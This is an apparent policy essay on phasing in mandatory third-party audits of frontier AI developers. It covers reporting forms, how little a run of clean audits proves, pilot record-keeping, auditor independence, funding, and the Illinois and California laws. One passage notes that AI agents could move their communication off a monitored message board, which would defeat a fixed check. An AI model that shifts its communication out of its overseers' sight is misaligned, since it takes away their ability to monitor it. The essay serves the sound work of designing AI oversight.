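| Rule | The check becomes compulsory | The legislature, with a regulator for the details | The rule fixes today's method in place |
| Scheduled review | Reviewers ask whether the check still finds omissions | A body that did not write the rule | Nobody kept the figures |

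The easiest step is to adopt a common reporting form. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, proposes a minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors report any subject they left out and why, including when they were denied access. According to AISI, government institutes have not settled how flexible a template should be. One compromise would be a template with fixed fields for access, payment and timing, which apply to every audit, and free text for methods.

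Illinois has taken a small step in this direction. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the summaries in large developers' transparency reports must be machine-readable, which would let researchers compile them automatically.

An auditor could deposit the full report with a public body and publish only a summary. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which needs full details of a weakness to repair it. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, by contrast, keeps its reviews confidential, though a plant may announce that one took place (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Confidentiality may help operators speak frankly, but it would leave a legislature with no reviews to compare.

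Comparing models also requires consistent methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, advises them to score every model in the same way. They may vary the prompts to find out the most each model can do. Even with identical scoring, small differences in scores are weak evidence that one model is better. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 does not show that another model is better.

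Draft standards already exist for automated benchmark tests, the easiest part of an audit. NIST invited comments on its guide to these tests until March 2026, and the network's guide builds on it. But the network's guide leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, which together make up much of a frontier audit. A legislature in a hurry might require only the benchmark tests because they already have a standard.

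Developers can also gain influence at this stage. NIST plans to write a "zero draft" of a broader testing standard and give it to standards bodies, where it expects to have no more say than any other contributor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has described how its member firms approach third-party assessments. Developers know which tests are practical, so their accounts are useful evidence, but a drafting committee needs enough other members to outvote them.

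For the trial, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their questions and pass marks before anyone knows the results. A second auditor with the same access could then repeat some of the work. If a check passes the trial, the rule should state the check's aim and let auditors choose the technique. For example, it might require auditors to test whether records are complete, using a source the developer does not control. A rule that required 100 messages from a message board would be useless once agents found another way to communicate.

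The text of California's SB 813 on GovBuddy requires the state to review its criteria for auditors "regularly" but sets no interval. NIST (2026) has published an approach to measuring the impact of AI standards. Measuring a rule's impact requires data from before it took effect, so data collection has to start during the trial.

### How little a run of clean audits proves

Suppose that a pilot produces *n* audits and none finds a major failure, meaning a serious fault in a developer's safety controls. If a proportion *p* of developers have such a fault, and every audit would detect it, the chance that all *n* audits come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

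*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Real audits miss things. If an audit detects only a fraction *d* of major failures, the limit becomes the same figure divided by *d*. The last column assumes that auditors detect half:

| Audits, all clean | Highest plausible failure rate, perfect audits | Highest plausible failure rate, audits that detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 79% |
| 12 | 22% | 44% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
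| 59 | 5% | 10% |

A dozen developers with one audit a year each would need almost five years to reach 59 audits.

The formula also assumes that the audits are independent, which is doubtful when the same few companies are audited repeatedly. If a pilot audits three developers four times each, and each company's controls hardly change between audits, it has tested three sets of controls rather than 12, and the limit for three is 63%.

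Refusals weaken the evidence further. If a government invites ten developers and six accept, it learns nothing about the other four from six clean audits. Even if those audits were perfect, 40% of the industry could have serious faults.

A pilot audit program that finds no faults is therefore a weak argument against a mandate. It does not support a mandate either, because the result would be the same if every developer were sound. A single confirmed fault is more informative, because it proves that such faults exist and that auditors can find them.

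### What a pilot should record

A pilot can teach a legislature much more than the number of failures if the organizers keep a record of the following:

- **Refusals.** Every developer they invited, who declined, any reasons given, and every audit that began but did not finish.
- **Disputes over access.** What the auditor asked for, what the developer withheld, how long the argument lasted and who settled it. If most disputes concern training records, for instance, the statute should name training records.
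- **Terms.** Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what share of the auditor's income came from that client.
- **Timing.** When the audit started and finished, compared with the dates when staff and then customers began using the model.
- **Interviews.** Whether managers or lawyers were in the room. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaching their contracts.
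- **Findings.** Each fault, how serious it was, which method exposed it, and whether the developer already knew.
- **Misses.** How many deliberately planted faults the auditor failed to find, or how many faults a second auditor found that the first had missed. Planted faults give a direct estimate of *d*.
- **Changes to the report.** What the developer asked the auditor to alter or remove, and what the auditor agreed to.
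- **Repairs.** What the developer fixed, when, and whether anyone checked.
- **Cost.** Hours and money on both sides, which would show what size of company a mandate could reasonably cover.
- **Later incidents.** Serious failures at every developer, including those that refused.

Much of this would embarrass someone, so the organizers should agree on the list before the first audit. A developer that joins a pilot on those terms has weaker grounds to object afterwards.

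### What a compliance audit can cover

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough. They wrote about voluntary compliance reviews, but their options also show which choices a statute has to make, and which ones Illinois has left open:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Illinois |
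|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | Big Four with an AI evaluation firm | Big Four with several kinds of specialist | Any competent firm with no financial interest |
| Information | Organization charts, board minutes, public documents | Adds process documents and staff interviews | Adds daily operations and technical systems | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" |
| Assessment | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls | Not specified |
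| Disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Public summary, with details for key parties | Public summary and redacted report |
| If the company fails | No delay to releases | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until a wider set of areas complies | No automatic delay |
| Timing | When convenient | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

Illinois requires more disclosure than the comprehensive option but goes no further on consequences than the minimalist one. It also lets the auditor choose the method of assessment, which may matter most. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep its safety case, the argument that a model is safe, accurate after release. An auditor working from that promise alone has to form a general impression. If the developer first turns the promise into controls, such as a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release, the auditor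 can check whether each one happened.

Some voluntary commitments are too vague to audit. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause under which Anthropic "may" seek outside expert advice before certain decisions, and the company can't break it because it requires nothing. They recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a definite action, and asking reviewers to list every commitment that was too vague to test. Legislators could use those lists when drafting requirements. If auditors at four developers reported that they could not test the promises about in-house use, for example, a legislature would know to make its rules on that subject precise.

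The choices also constrain one another. It makes little sense to hire an AI evaluation firm to read organization charts, or to write detailed controls if the auditor isn't allowed to see records showing whether staff carried them out.

### Public or private auditors

A legislature could also have public officials do some of the auditing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes, eight American and one European, in fields that included aviation, medical software, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. From these they derived a three-step method:

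1. Judge how critical the audit is. Potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information all strengthen the case for a public auditor, or at least a publicly appointed one.
2. Ask who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Match each part of the audit to the auditor that fits.

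For advanced AI, they would have public bodies take part directly in tests of dangerous capabilities that require access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could run standard benchmark tests and do most audits of governance and security. Illinois's audits are mainly about governance, so on this reasoning private auditors are a sensible choice there if somebody oversees them, but the state has not arranged that oversight.

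Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a market like America's would need hundreds of audit staff. They scaled other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue, then about $25 billion a year, and the results vary widely depending on the regulator. Scaling from aviation's 1,800 staff gives 600–900, while scaling from nuclear cybersecurity's 40 gives 1,250–2,000. Revenue is also a poor guide, as they partly acknowledge, because it can grow tenfold while the number of developers stays the same.

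Stein and colleagues' case studies describe who audits in each industry but do not measure how well the audits work. They report that in several industries, including aviation and medical products, public bodies first learned through continued access to companies, then wrote standard guidelines, and only later let private auditors take over some of the work. Advocates of voluntary audits usually propose the reverse order, in which private firms learn first and the state follows. Stein and colleagues point out that private parties may not share what they learn, so a government that lets them go first should at least require them to deposit their reports.

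### Who will perform Illinois's audits

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. No single type of firm has all of it yet. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that accounting firms know how to audit a company against a set of controls but have yet to combine this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist laboratories have the expertise but mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers. (Both Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they may hope to do some of this work themselves.)

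McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the Illinois law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer other than their fee. Saying that it forbids all relationships between them goes too far. It is less clear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, counts as a financial interest. The state could settle this in guidance before 2028.

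Homewood and colleagues reached a similar view, rating the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise but high on reputation, handling secrets and experience of compliance reviews. They rated evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews. The obvious solution is a joint team, with an accounting firm in charge and an evaluation firm as subcontractor. But each firm could assume the other has checked something, so Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report.

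Whether there are enough auditors depends on what the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for four months to check compliance, that would be a year's work for about 33 full-time staff, whom the field and the accounting firms could probably supply.

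Testing models takes far more people than auditing compliance. Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat can occupy up to a dozen auditors. If ten developers each release three models a year, and 12 people spend a month on each of four threats for each model, the work requires 120 full-time specialists. Many of the people with those skills work for governments or hold shares in the companies. Lawmakers could therefore require compliance audits well before they could require thorough outside testing of every model.

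California chose to license auditors before requiring audits, while Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. A state that licenses early has to guess what makes an auditor competent, and may favour the firms that exist at the time. If it waits, weak auditors may already have most of the clients when licensing begins. Accountants are lobbying before the rules are final, and CalCPA's *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026) asks California's policymakers to build on the accounting profession's existing framework.

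A provisional licence would avoid some of this. For the first two years, any firm that met a modest standard could audit if it filed every report with the state. The state could then have other auditors repeat a sample of the audits and grant full licences to the firms whose findings were confirmed. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could do this and withdraw accreditation from bad firms. They would model it on the board that has overseen the auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal. They also suggest training academics, who have many of the technical skills and fewer ties to the industry.

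### Who pays and who chooses

Developers can pay for audits without choosing or directly hiring the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. At mid-2025 spending levels, each company would contribute about $10–50 million.

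If six companies each paid $10 million into a fund and each had an AAL-2 audit costing $2 million, the audits would use $12 million of the $60 million, leaving the rest for repeat audits and training. But a voluntary fund has the same weakness as a voluntary audit, because a company that dislikes a report can stop contributing. A legislature could fix this by making the contribution a levy.

The main alternatives deal with different parts of the problem:

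- **The developer pays its own auditor.** This is simple and lets auditors build up knowledge of a client, but it rewards leniency. Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist with six equal frontier clients would get about 17% from each.
- **A regulator assigns the auditor.** Developers can no longer shop around, as in the Gujarat experiment. This needs several qualified firms, since a random draw means little if only one of three has no conflict of interest.
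- **Insurers pay.** They want an accurate account of the losses they might have to cover. They have less reason to care about anything beyond that, so an insurer whose liability stops at $1 billion gains nothing from learning whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $2 trillion.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. A pilot could provide some evidence by paying half its auditors from a fund and having developers pay the rest, but with so few audits it could detect only a large difference between the two groups.

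### Inducements short of a mandate

Governments can also reward developers for being audited. Developers would probably most value protection from lawsuits, which California considered and then removed from SB 813. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified firms would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when someone deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented. Auditors may need some protection too. A small firm might decline to audit the riskiest models, which most need it, for fear that a developer will sue over an honest report.

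Audit requirements are easier to arrange through government purchasing. A department could require an audit at a stated assurance level before buying a model for a hospital or the armed forces. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the purchasing stage. Purchasing rules would not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government. Some developers sell very little to anyone, and Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence as one that does not prioritize outside customers.

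Insurers could offer lower premiums to audited companies. It is often unclear whether existing policies cover harm from AI, and some insurers are moving to exclude it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide pending requests for such exclusions quickly, so that companies know which risks they carry themselves. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be global and affect many policyholders at once, which makes them hard to insure.

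Inducements won't persuade a developer that has more to lose from an audit than the reward is worth. But they can improve the evidence from developers that accept, if the government attaches conditions. For example, the government could require any developer that wants the contract or the legal protection to submit every audit report from the past two years, including unfavourable ones, and to disclose any audit it cancelled. This would stop developers from trying several auditors and showing the government only the best result.

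### Start dates, triggers and expiry clauses

The simplest phased mandate has a fixed start date. Illinois's begins on 1 January 2028 or, as Skadden notes, 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A fixed date lets everyone plan ahead, and the duty begins without anyone having to prove anything. But the date stays the same even if the danger grows faster than expected.

A trigger makes audits compulsory once a set condition is met, and its wording affects how developers behave beforehand. If a mandate began once voluntary audits had found two serious faults, developers would have a reason to refuse audits or keep them narrow. Because the numbers are small, a clean record could also last for years by luck. A trigger based on participation would instead give developers a reason to volunteer. For example, the law could impose compulsory audits on any large developer that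 had not deposited a full report by a certain date. The law would need to define a full report, or a two-week test of the public product might qualify.

A legislature worried about the supply of auditors could make audits mandatory once a set number of firms, such as six, have qualified. Developers might then gain from keeping a sixth firm from qualifying, so the law should also set a date by which the mandate takes effect regardless.

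The threshold that decides which companies are covered can go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training. Developers now also improve models through later training and by letting them compute for longer on each answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving someone the power to change the threshold, and suggest that expert regulators could quickly exempt companies that pose little risk.

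An expiry clause ends a law unless the legislature renews it. It can end a bad mandate that the legislature would have neglected to repeal, but also a good one that the legislature neglects to renew. In the earlier ten-year illustration, a mandate was equally likely to be worth 100 a year or −40, and the legislature learned which after two years. If a bad mandate has a 75% chance of repeal, a mandate without an expiry clause has an expected value of 420. With expiry after two years, and a 75% chance that the legislature renews a good mandate, the expected value is 60 + (400 × 0.75), or 360. The expiry clause raises the expected value only if the chance of renewal is above 90%.

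A legislature can get most of the benefit of an expiry date by applying it only to the list of required checks. The list could lapse every two years, so that the regulator would have to justify each check again using the reports it had received. The duty to be audited, the auditor's right of access and the requirement to deposit reports could be permanent.
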